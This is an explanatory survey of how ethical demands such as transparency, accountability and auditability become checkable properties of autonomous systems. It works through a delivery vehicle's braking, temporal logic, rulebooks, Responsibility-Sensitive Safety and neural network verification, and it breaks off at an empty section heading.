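# Verification, transparency and auditability as research problems in the control and learning of autonomous systems

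## What do transparency, accountability and auditability ask of an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over some period without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks for a user. When an ordinary machine causes harm, an investigator can usually ask its operator what happened. With an autonomous system, no person made the individual choice, so legislators, professional bodies and the public have asked for substitutes: transparency about what the system did and why, accountability for the results, and auditability by outsiders. Meeting these ethical and legal demands takes work in control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems), formal verification (the use of proof to check programs and machines) and machine learning. Some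 of that work is textbook material, but the rest is still open research.

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe seven levels of autonomy, from a machine whose operator does everything to one that needs no human intervention. They distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that crosses a room unaided may need no more help than one that also plans its own cleaning times, but its scope is narrower because it has fewer things to decide.

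### A delivery vehicle at a crossing

Consider a delivery vehicle that approaches a pedestrian crossing at speed v, with a distance d still to go. Its brakes can slow it by at most b = 4 m/s², that is, by 4 metres per second in every second. Under full braking it stops after v/b seconds, and since its average speed over that time is v/2, it covers v²/(2b) metres. It can stop before the crossing only if

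d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 8 m/s, about 29 km/h, the vehicle needs 64/8 = 8 m to stop. If the crossing is 10 m away, it has 2 m to spare.

This assumes that the brakes act the instant a pedestrian appears. In practice the camera, computer and brakes take time to respond, and the vehicle keeps its speed during this delay of τ seconds, so the condition becomes d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b). With a half-second delay, the vehicle needs 4 + 8 = 12 m to stop, so a distance of 12 m leaves no margin. From 10 m, it has only 6 m left to brake in and reaches the crossing still moving at 4 m/s. To stop from 10 m with that delay, it would have to approach at no more than about 7.1 m/s.

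The *controller*, also called a policy, is the rule that turns what the vehicle senses into what it does. "Brake fully when a pedestrian is on the crossing" is a controller. The controller and the physical world together form a *closed loop*, in which each affects the other over time. Braking changes the speed, which changes what the sensors measure next, which changes the next command. Engineers study the whole loop rather than the rule alone because half a second of delay made the vehicle unsafe even though the rule stayed the same.

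### Learned components and written requirements

The one-line rule depends on whether a pedestrian is there. Nobody has written by hand a dependable rule for determining that from camera images, so developers use a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour they fit to data. It is usually a *neural network*, which performs many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, often after replacing negative values with zero. The first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last might return a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian. During training, a program runs the network on many labelled images and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. A finished network can hold millions of weights, and engineers generally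 cannot find a single weight that represents "pedestrian".

Developers accept this because learned components can handle problems that handwritten rules cannot. In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice as a compromise, because systems built from explicit symbolic rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

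The difficulty is clearest in aviation, where engineers have the most settled habits for checking software. Under DO-178C, the guidance for certifying airborne software, developers link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of those lines and to the test results. An inspector can follow the links both ways to confirm that every requirement has been implemented and that no code lacks a requirement. This is easy for the one-line braking rule, but for a pedestrian detector the link between requirement and code breaks. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the source code of such a component is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. An inspector who reads the program will find the same multiplications and additions whatever the network has been trained to recognise. In slides for an advisory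 committee, the FAA (2024), the US aviation regulator, listed the same difficulty with low-level requirements and added that traditional software assurance has no rules for reviewing training data.

People in the field often describe the problem as one of determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes CoDANN II, a European report on design assurance for neural networks, as saying that the link from requirements to implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". This is right about the link, because developers have to infer from the images they tried how the system will handle the images the vehicle encounters on the road. The network itself can still be deterministic. A typical detector whose weights no longer change gives the same score for the same image, given the same arithmetic, and a tester can repeat the test as often as he likes.

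Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, reported that most people regarded machine-learning systems as impossible to verify for safety-critical use. They gave two reasons: a system that keeps learning can invalidate any earlier check, and the inside of a trained network is opaque. Standards writers have dealt with continued learning by excluding it. The first version of the aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples, according to the trade publication The Air Current. EUROCAE, the European body drafting the standard with the American SAE, still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Opacity is harder to exclude from a standard's scope, but it is less of an obstacle to proof than Winfield and Jirotka's summary suggests.

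### Five properties that come apart

Researchers use the main terms loosely. Farrell and colleagues note that transparency, explainability and interpretability still have no universally accepted definitions. The meaning of "accountability" varies even more. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, whose definition appears in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), defines it as the need to explain and justify one's decisions to those one deals with. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives accountability and auditability a single definition, as the mechanisms for reconstructing actions and assigning them to "responsible actors or system components". A system can satisfy one of these definitions of accountability and fail the other, so narrower definitions are worth having.

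A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the vehicle never enters the crossing while a person is on it". *Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification, and the model of the world behind it, suit the purpose. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every case the model allows. A verification method is *sound* if every claim it proves is true. Some methods produce a *certificate*, a mathematical object that implies the property and is easier to check than to find.

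The system in the braking example is verified but not validated. The proof that a vehicle can stop within v²/(2b) metres is correct, but a vehicle designed around it will still roll into the crossing because the model omits the delay. Farrell and colleagues describe a less artificial case, a spacecraft with a camera, an arm and a gripper for catching debris in orbit. Its engineers wrote down 20 requirements, such as where to grasp and how hard. They checked the system with both proofs and *runtime monitors*, programs that watch a running system and report or react when a stated condition fails. The monitors detected faults the team had deliberately injected. On a physical testbed, however, the team found that requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

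*Transparency* is the degree to which a given person can find out what a system did and why. It depends on the person because a log file that is enough for an engineer is useless to a pedestrian. An explanation must also be *faithful*, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the decision, not just a plausible one.

A system can be proved to have a property without being transparent, accountable or auditable. Cofer (2023) described how a verification tool called Marabou was used to check a neural network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. The check confirmed, as expected, that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found that, at the minimum distance, the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder, which nobody had intended. The favourable result holds in every situation that the property describes,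 which no number of test flights could establish. But it does not explain why the network turns when it does, so an engineer who relied on it still could not explain the controller's decisions.

A system can also be transparent without having been shown to work well enough for use. DAISY, another of the workshop's case studies, is a robot-assisted system for sorting patients in an emergency department. It applies rules that clinicians specified, and its designers deliberately kept its reasoning open to examination, so a doctor can see why it suggests a diagnosis. The workshop lists evaluation with real patients among the open problems.

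A system is *auditable* if someone other than its operator can use evidence to check claims about it. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish this from transparency, since an independent examiner may be able to assess a system against a standard even if the system is not transparent, although transparency helps. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies such proofs to audits of AI-enabled software, an extreme case in which the auditor learns that the system complies with a rule without seeing the system.

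*Accountability* is an arrangement in which some person or body must answer for what a system does and can face consequences. Records alone don't create it. Suppose the delivery vehicle hits someone, and a complete, tamper-proof log shows that the detector gave the pedestrian a score of 0.43 when the threshold for braking was 0.5. One company supplied the detector, the manufacturer set the threshold, and the operator chose the speed. If no law or contract settles which of them answers for the combined result, nobody has to, even if everyone agrees on what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction by defining a defensible audit verdict with five parts, of which the action is only one. The other four are the context in which the action occurred, whether it complied with a stated policy, the responsible component or chain of responsibility, and a guarantee that nobody has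 altered the record.

An explanation of a failure can name something that cannot be held responsible. "The detector failed" names a component, and a component cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Winfield and Jirotka note in parentheses that the AI itself cannot be responsible when a system's decision turns out disastrously wrong.

To put a vehicle on the road, a developer normally has to combine all this material in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Conventional software has an established route from such evidence to approval, but according to NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, it is unclear whether autonomous and AI-enabled systems have one.

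### The principles of Ethically Aligned Design

Much of the vocabulary above entered engineering through statements of ethical principle. Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of principles for robotics and AI by the end of 2017, seven of them from that year alone. One of the most elaborate came from the IEEE, the international professional association of electrical and electronics engineers. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition appeared in 2019 after a three-year process with hundreds of contributors, sets out eight general principles for what it calls autonomous and intelligent systems:

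1. Human rights: people should create and operate these systems so as to respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. Well-being: creators should treat increased human well-being as a primary criterion of success.
3. Data agency: individuals should be able to access their data, share it securely and keep control over their identity.
4. Effectiveness: creators and operators should provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
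5. Transparency: the basis of a particular decision should always be discoverable.
6. Accountability: systems should provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made.
7. Awareness of misuse: creators should guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. Competence: creators should specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators should adhere to it.

The document is not binding, but IEEE's *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation* (2026), which marks ten years of the initiative, credits it with a series of standards and a certification programme. One of these standards, IEEE 7001, defines testable levels of transparency. The IEEE Control Systems Society also takes up ethical questions in its research road map.

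Engineers will find effectiveness the most familiar principle, since verification and validation produce evidence of fitness for purpose. IEEE's recommendations on effectiveness are concrete. For autonomous vehicles, they include separate measurements for a single vehicle and for a whole fleet, with confidence intervals where the figures come from samples. Transparency and accountability are less familiar, and the technical requirements in IEEE's wording of the two are easy to confuse.

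### A discoverable basis and an unambiguous rationale

A basis is discoverable if somebody with the right access could find it. For the delivery vehicle, this mainly means keeping the camera frames, the speed, the controller's internal state and the exact version of the weights. An investigator can then replay the moment and vary it, for instance by brightening the image or moving the pedestrian half a metre, to see what would have made the vehicle brake. IEEE recommends storing sensor and internal data securely for accident investigators, as in an aircraft's flight recorder, and European law already requires logging in high-risk systems. Winfield and Jirotka call such a device an ethical black box and say that it would make discovery much easier but would not guarantee it.

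The system or its makers have to provide an unambiguous rationale for its actions. This requires a vocabulary of reasons with fixed meanings and a dependable connection between the reason given and the action taken. A handwritten rule, such as "pedestrian on crossing, distance 10 m, therefore brake", has both built in. Neither is automatic with a neural network, where several explanations (the dark coat, the low sun, the angle of the body) may fit the same output equally well, and someone has to specify what would make one of them correct.

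The number of decisions is also a problem. A controller that issues twenty commands a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, nearly all of them to carry on as before. IEEE's summary of the principle covers "all decisions made", while the heading of the detailed chapter omits "all". Only the looser version is practical if a person is to read the results, but someone must then choose which decisions should come with a reason.

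Neither demand implies the other. In the accident above, a replay would establish that the score was 0.43, that the threshold was 0.5, and that the vehicle therefore did not brake. That is a complete causal basis, but it is of little use to a family that wants to know why the system scored a person in plain view at 0.43. Conversely, a developer could attach a module that prints "no pedestrian present" whenever the vehicle fails to brake. The sentence is unambiguous and comes with every such decision, so the wording of the accountability principle allows it even when it is false. Exposing the false sentence requires the discoverable basis, so the value of a rationale depends on how well it can be checked.

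IEEE's own recommendations under accountability hardly address rationales. IEEE recommends that legislatures and courts clarify liability, and that creators and operators register details such as a system's intended use, training data, sensors, algorithms and optimisation goals, so that it is always possible to find out who is legally responsible. These measures are sensible, and much easier than meeting the requirement in the heading.

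IEEE's further claim that accountability is impossible without transparency seems too strong. A law could make the operator pay for every injury at the crossing regardless of cause, so somebody would be accountable even if nobody understood how the vehicle worked. The claim is more convincing when it comes to assigning blame and deciding what to repair. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that breaks the speed limit because it has the limit wrong with one that speeds because this seems the only way to avoid an accident. An investigator could not tell the two apart from a speed record alone. The first car needs better information about speed limits. Whether the second needs changing depends partly on the law, and Fisher and colleagues note that German law, at the time of writing, forbade speeding even to save a life.

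For the delivery vehicle, the demands come down to the following questions.

| Demand | Technical question | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| What to require | Which precise statement captures the duty not to endanger pedestrians? | "Never enter while a person is on the crossing", with stated limits on speed and delay |
| How to prove it | Does the closed loop, including the learned detector, meet that statement in every case the model allows? | Does braking always start while d is at least vτ + v²/(2b)? |
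| How to explain it | What actually produced the decision, and can the person asking understand the answer? | Why did the pedestrian score only 0.43? |
| What to record | Which data would let someone reconstruct the decision later? | Camera frames, speed, distance, score, brake command, times, version of the weights |
| What an outsider can check | Which claims can an examiner confirm without trusting the operator? | Was the delay really no more than 0.5 s? |
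| Who is responsible | Which person or body answers for which part of a failure? | The detector's supplier, the manufacturer who set the threshold, or the operator who chose the speed |

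## How does an ethical requirement become a property that can be checked?

No program can test the requirement "do not endanger people at the crossing" as it stands. Programs test conditions on measurable things such as positions, speeds and times, so somebody has to define "endanger" in those terms. It could mean hitting a person, entering the crossing while a person is on it, coming within a metre of anyone, or approaching too fast to stop. These definitions can give different results for the same event. A vehicle that stops just short of the crossing, half a metre from a child, has not hit anyone or entered the crossing, but it has come within a metre of a person.

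Charisi, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that engineers can implement a general ethical term only by restricting it to one interpretation, preferably a clear one, because they cannot program every meaning the term might take in context.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the developer settles on the reading that the vehicle never enters the crossing while a person is on it. The usual language for such statements is *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its formulas are true or false of a *trace*, a record of what happened at successive moments. Three operators do most of the work:

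- "always P" means that P holds at every moment from now on.
- "eventually P" means that P holds at some moment, now or later.
- "P until Q" means that Q holds at some moment, and P holds at every moment before it.

The requirement becomes

always (person on crossing → vehicle not on crossing),

where the arrow means "if … then". A vehicle that never leaves the depot satisfies this formula perfectly. To get any deliveries, the developer must add something like "always (vehicle waiting → eventually vehicle past the crossing)". If people never stop crossing, no vehicle can satisfy both formulas, so the developer must also write down an assumption that the crossing clears from time to time.

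"Until" needs similar care because, under the definition above, the second event must eventually happen. The formula for "the vehicle stays off the crossing until the crossing is clear" is therefore false if a person never leaves the crossing, even if the vehicle never enters it. If the requirement is meant to bind only the vehicle, it can be written with the logicians' weaker version of "until", which does not require the second event to happen.

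A less visible choice is whether "person on crossing" refers to a real person or to the detector's output. If it means "the detector's score is at least 0.5", the vehicle that scored a pedestrian at 0.43 and drove on complied with the formula. If it means a real person, the formula expresses the duty, but a proof must then cover the detector as well as the brakes, and proving properties of neural networks is a separate problem.

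### Scoring a near miss

*Signal temporal logic* works with measured quantities that vary over time, and its operators can have time limits. A developer can write, for example, "always, if a person steps onto the crossing, then within 0.5 seconds the brakes are fully on". The logic also defines a numerical score, usually called robustness, for how strongly a trace satisfies a formula. This score can distinguish a miss by a centimetre from a miss by ten metres, which a true-or-false verdict cannot.

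A rule might require the vehicle to always stay at least 1 m away while a pedestrian is present. If the distances at three successive measurements are 3.0, 1.9 and 1.4 m, subtracting 1 from each gives margins of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the score is 0.4. If the last distance had been 0.8 m, the score would have been −0.2, and a negative score means a violation. "Eventually" takes the largest value, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

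The score of 0.4 means that the vehicle would still have kept the rule at those three moments if every distance measurement were wrong by less than 0.4 m. Engineers can also run a simulator repeatedly to search for the situation with the lowest score, which directs them towards near misses before they find a collision.

The score depends on how the engineers set it up. It reflects only the worst moment, so a vehicle that stays 1.4 m from a pedestrian for a minute scores the same as one that is that close only for an instant. It also mixes units. If a second condition limits the speed near a pedestrian and the vehicle is 0.3 m/s below the limit, the combined score is 0.3, the smaller of the distance margin (0.4) and the speed margin (0.3). In kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 1.08 and the combined score rises to 0.4, although the vehicle's behaviour is the same. The sign, and so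 the verdict, doesn't change, but anyone who uses the size of the score to compare two controllers has to decide how many metres of distance are equivalent to one metre per second of speed.

### Ranked rules

Formulas of this kind give no guidance once a violation is unavoidable. In section 1's example, a vehicle 10 m from the crossing with a half-second delay cannot stop in time. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and they used it on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. A speed limit rule can score the time the car spends above the limit. A rule against hitting people can score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking lowers the violation score even when the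 car cannot avoid a collision.

A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities among them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The priorities can be incomplete. Suppose that, to pass an obstacle, a car can either stay in its lane with too little clearance or cross the lane line with plenty. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, neither path is better and the manufacturer may choose. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses an existing strict preference. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the order and leave the rest to manufacturers.

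One of their experiments shows how much a priority can matter. They made the planner register two vehicles appearing about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, each approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car kept to its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second rulebook leads to a faster impact but a better legal position, which is a moral choice that some people would defend.

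Under strict priority, if clearance outranks journey time, an hour's detour is justified to make up a one-millimetre shortfall in clearance. Designers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum, but then someone must choose the weights. The definition also ranks outcomes rather than risks, so designers need another method to compare a certain small harm with a small chance of a large one.

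### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A rule about fault needs a definition of fault. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the car-technology company Mobileye, propose one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. This duty requires people to take "reasonable care" when doing things that could hurt others. They turn the duty into five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken", and express these as inequalities.

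"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a formula because road testing is impractical as proof of safety. To show statistically that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after each change to the planning software.

For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

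d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the least it will brake afterwards. The front car has speed w and brakes at no more than B. If the obstacle ahead is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, w and a are zero, and the formula reduces to the delivery vehicle's stopping condition, which gave 12 m at 8 m/s. If the vehicle might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² during its half-second delay, the distance rises to about 14.4 m.

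The proof that a car obeying the formula never hits the car in front works by induction. When the gap first shrinks to the safe distance, the rear car can by definition still stop in time, even if the front car brakes as hard as B allows. The rear car must then brake until it has stopped or the gap is safe again, and it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. No collision can occur between one safe moment and the next, so none ever occurs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal treatment, contains separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other, where both must brake.

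Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant only to ensure that a car never causes an accident, since a careful car can still be hit by others. It also assumes that the hardware and software work as intended. Within those limits, its safe-distance formula helps to determine who is at fault, which rulebooks do not do. Censi and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that ranking at-fault collisions above others "fully captures" the concept of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, because their ranking only directs the planner to avoid fault.

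The rule still depends on a judgement of what is "reasonable", because someone has to choose its parameters. Suppose both cars are travelling at 8 m/s and the rear car has the values that gave 14.4 m. If the designer assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 10.4 m. Assuming a limit of 6 m/s² reduces the gap to about 9.0 m, but the proof then doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than that. With no limit, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulation should set these parameters to "reasonable values".

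### Rules gathered from stakeholders

Safe distances can express duties to avoid collisions, but not what privacy, consent or dignity requires, which engineers usually learn by asking people. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that establishes what a system should do. The method turns stakeholders' values into goals and the goals into tasks, which software then translates into "SLEEC" (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional deadlines and exceptions, so a lawyer or a resident can read it and object to it. A rule for the delivery vehicle might read "when a person steps onto the crossing, then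 brake fully within 0.5 seconds, unless the road is icy".

Silva Junior and colleagues' case study is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver when the patient's risk is high. Another blocks the notification if the patient has asked for privacy and has not consented to escalation. The rules conflict when both conditions hold. An automatic checker finds such conflicts and lists the rules involved. In one run, it found that a patient's new consent settings could take effect while outdoor monitoring was still under way, leaving the controller with no permissible action. The researchers leave the choice between conflicting values to negotiation, in which safety and certification requirements are fixed while autonomy, privacy and fairness allow some trade-offs.

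Their example also shows how a value can be lost when it is turned into a formula. They represent autonomy by consent, and the goal stated in words is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The printed formula forbids monitoring through an unauthorised sensor if the patient's consent status is "full". For patients who have given partial or no consent, and who most need protection, the condition is false and the formula forbids nothing. Other rules may protect them, but someone who checked only this formula would find it satisfied even if the system monitored these patients through unauthorised sensors.

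### Proving that an agent picks the least bad option

Once ethical concerns have been ranked, we can prove that a program follows the ranking. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) using *model checking*, in which a tool explores every possible execution of a model of the system. Their program is a *rational agent*, which uses explicit beliefs, goals and plans to make an autonomous system's high-level decisions, while conventional control software carries them out. They showed that the agent executes the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

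*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, illustrates the method with an earlier prototype, built in 2013 for an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows the rules of the air. When its normal plans run out, it gets others from a planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a number, and higher numbers mark more serious concerns. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

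| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with severity |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent first compares the most severe concern under each plan, which rules out the field with people. The other two plans tie at severity 4, but the field with power lines also raises a concern of severity 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

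The 2013 proofs deal with another scenario, in which an intruding aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one and might appear or disappear at any moment. The model checker examined every order in which the evasive plans could succeed or fail. It confirmed formulas of the form "always, if the chosen plan violates this concern, then every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious". Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states of the model. Dennis and colleagues left open how the method would scale.

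The proof assumes that people outside the system supply the ranking, that the designer knows every context in advance, that the aircraft is in only one context at a time, and that the planner's labels are correct. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. The agent also ignores how badly a plan would violate a concern and how likely the violation is. At the crossing, an agent whose detector has missed the pedestrian believes that the road is clear, so it can drive on and hit someone even though it chose the most ethical plan according to its beliefs.

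An error in the 2013 paper shows how little such a proof depends on the ranking being sensible. In a third scenario, the agent's aircraft loses its brakes on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The text assigns severity 4 to a collision with the manned aircraft and severity 1 to damage to the agent's own aircraft, and the agent correctly turns off the runway. The printed program reverses these numbers, so under the stated ordering it would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft. A model checker could still confirm that the program had followed its policy.

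Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, separate proving that the program implements the chosen ethics (verification) from checking in concrete scenarios that the chosen ethics gives the right answers (validation). For an emergency landing, they checked every combination of available sites to confirm that the aircraft would use a public road only if no empty field was available.

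### Combining many people's interests

The rules so far concern duties to people in a system's way. Many controllers instead divide something scarce, such as road space, water or electricity, among people who want different things. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory to the objectives of such controllers. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

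Suppose the delivery vehicle has ten hours a day to divide between two districts. District A is compact, so each hour of service there saves residents 3 hours of errands, while an hour in District B, which is spread out, saves only 1. Three common objectives each give a different timetable.

| Objective | Hours for A | Hours for B | Saved in A | Saved in B | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
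| Largest total | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Best result for the worse-off district | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Largest product of the two savings (Nash) | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Maximising the total leaves district B with nothing. Making the worse-off district as well off as possible halves the total. Mathematics cannot settle which timetable is right, but it can show the assumptions behind each one. Adding up the savings makes sense only if an hour saved in A counts the same as an hour saved in B. Helping the worse-off district requires only a judgement about which district is worse off. The Nash objective, named after the mathematician John Nash, requires no comparison between the districts, but it needs a benchmark, which here is no service at all.

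The difference matters when the figures are uncertain. If each hour of service in A actually saved 0.75 hours, maximizing the total would give all ten hours to B, while the worse-off rule would give A about 5.7 hours. The Nash timetable would still give each district five hours, because rescaling one district's benefits does not affect it.

Some popular measures of fairness can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. The Gini index measures inequality, with zero meaning perfect equality. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome in which two people have losses of 1 and 2 with one in which they each have a loss of 3. A controller that minimised the Gini index would choose the second because the losses are equal.

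Their procedure ends with a report in which the designer states the objective, the weights and the assumption about comparing people as part of the specification. For a controller that acts repeatedly, the designer must also decide whether fairness applies to expected or actual results, and over what period. For feedback optimisation, one of the control methods they study, they can certify the outcome at which the system settles but not what people experience before then.

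### Does a formula hide the choice or expose it?

Critics object that formalising a contested value turns a political decision into a technical detail. The examples above strongly support this objection. A ranking that puts blame above the force of impact looks like an ordinary configuration setting, and a limit on another car's braking looks like an engineering question.

Defenders reply that somebody makes these choices anyway, and that a written rule at least gives opponents something to dispute. A controller trained on human driving also trades pedestrians' safety against journey time, but nobody can point to the line of code where it does so. The reply seems right, though limited. We could identify the reversed ranking and the gap in the consent formula above because the designers had published their rules.

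People who can read a rule may still not foresee its consequences. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that was meant to get people out during a fire at night. It followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology under which, among other things, a bad effect may never be the means to a good one. Switching on the lights had a value of −1, because it used electricity, and people's safety had a value of +10. People needed light to see their way out, so a bad effect was the means to their escape, and the system did not evacuate the house. The researchers who built the system had written every line of the model themselves, but they did not foresee this result and could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that stakeholders' approval of a set of rules does not make the rules correct.

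A rule also has to be public before anyone can dispute it. Censi and colleagues note that their published examples illustrate their philosophy but are not the exact specification the company uses. Formalisation makes a choice open to challenge only if outsiders can see the rule that is actually used, test it on cases that matter to them, and get it changed.

### Conflicts, vague words and who decides

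Conflicts between rules multiply quickly. The nuTonomy rulebook had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that could conflict. Censi and colleagues suggest sorting the rules into a dozen priority groups, which makes the ordering manageable, but they regard almost every priority below human safety as open to discussion. Contexts can also overlap. If one context ranks harm to people against damage to property, and another ranks harm to people against breaking an aviation rule, the agent may have no way to compare damaging property with breaking the aviation rule.

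Vague words pose a different problem. Courts decide what "reasonable care" means case by case, and the answer changes with custom, whereas a parameter keeps its value until someone updates it. Regulators could set different values for wet roads, ice or the streets around a school, but the list would cover only the circumstances they thought of. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use. The methods described here do so for selected duties, after people have interpreted them.

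The hardest problem is deciding who can legitimately set the priorities. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulation to settle those that concern safety and liability after public debate, and say that engineers should not choose them. Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, describe a project that instead uses a "software exoskeleton" to adjust a person's dealings with digital systems to that person's own ethics. That may work for privacy settings, but is a poor fit for the crossing. Autili and colleagues distinguish people who direct a system or respond to it from people in a passive role, who only experience its decisions. The pedestrian is passive, and may never have heard of the company whose vehicle is approaching.

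Perrier (2021), in *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability*, asks whether any procedure could choose among competing ethical settings for a driverless car. One such procedure would have everyone rank the options and then combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet three modest conditions together: it respects unanimous preferences, its ordering of two options does not depend on what people think of a third, and no single person dictates the result. Hall and colleagues point out that the difficulty eases if the method can also compare people, such as by who is worse off or who gains more. Someone must then judge how a pedestrian's risk compares with a customer's delay.

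## Can a neural network be proved to meet a requirement?

The rule "never enter the crossing while a person is on it" protects real people only if the detector recognises them, so a proof of the rule has to cover the detector's neural network. Researchers ask whether, for every input in a given set, the network's output lies in a set of allowed outputs. For the delivery vehicle, the inputs might be all images that differ slightly from one photograph of a pedestrian, and the allowed outputs all scores of at least 0.5. An input whose output is not allowed is a *counterexample*. A *verifier* is a program that tries to find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

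Testing can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), developers train and test networks on finite sets of inputs and expect them to generalise to unseen inputs. Those sets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the image has about 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

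Failures can also hide between tests. Most networks in this field use the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Three of them are enough to build a network whose output is zero except for a narrow spike:

y = 1000 · [ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.001) + ReLU(x − 0.002)].

A tester who tries x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on sees only zeros, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.001.

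### How hard the problem is

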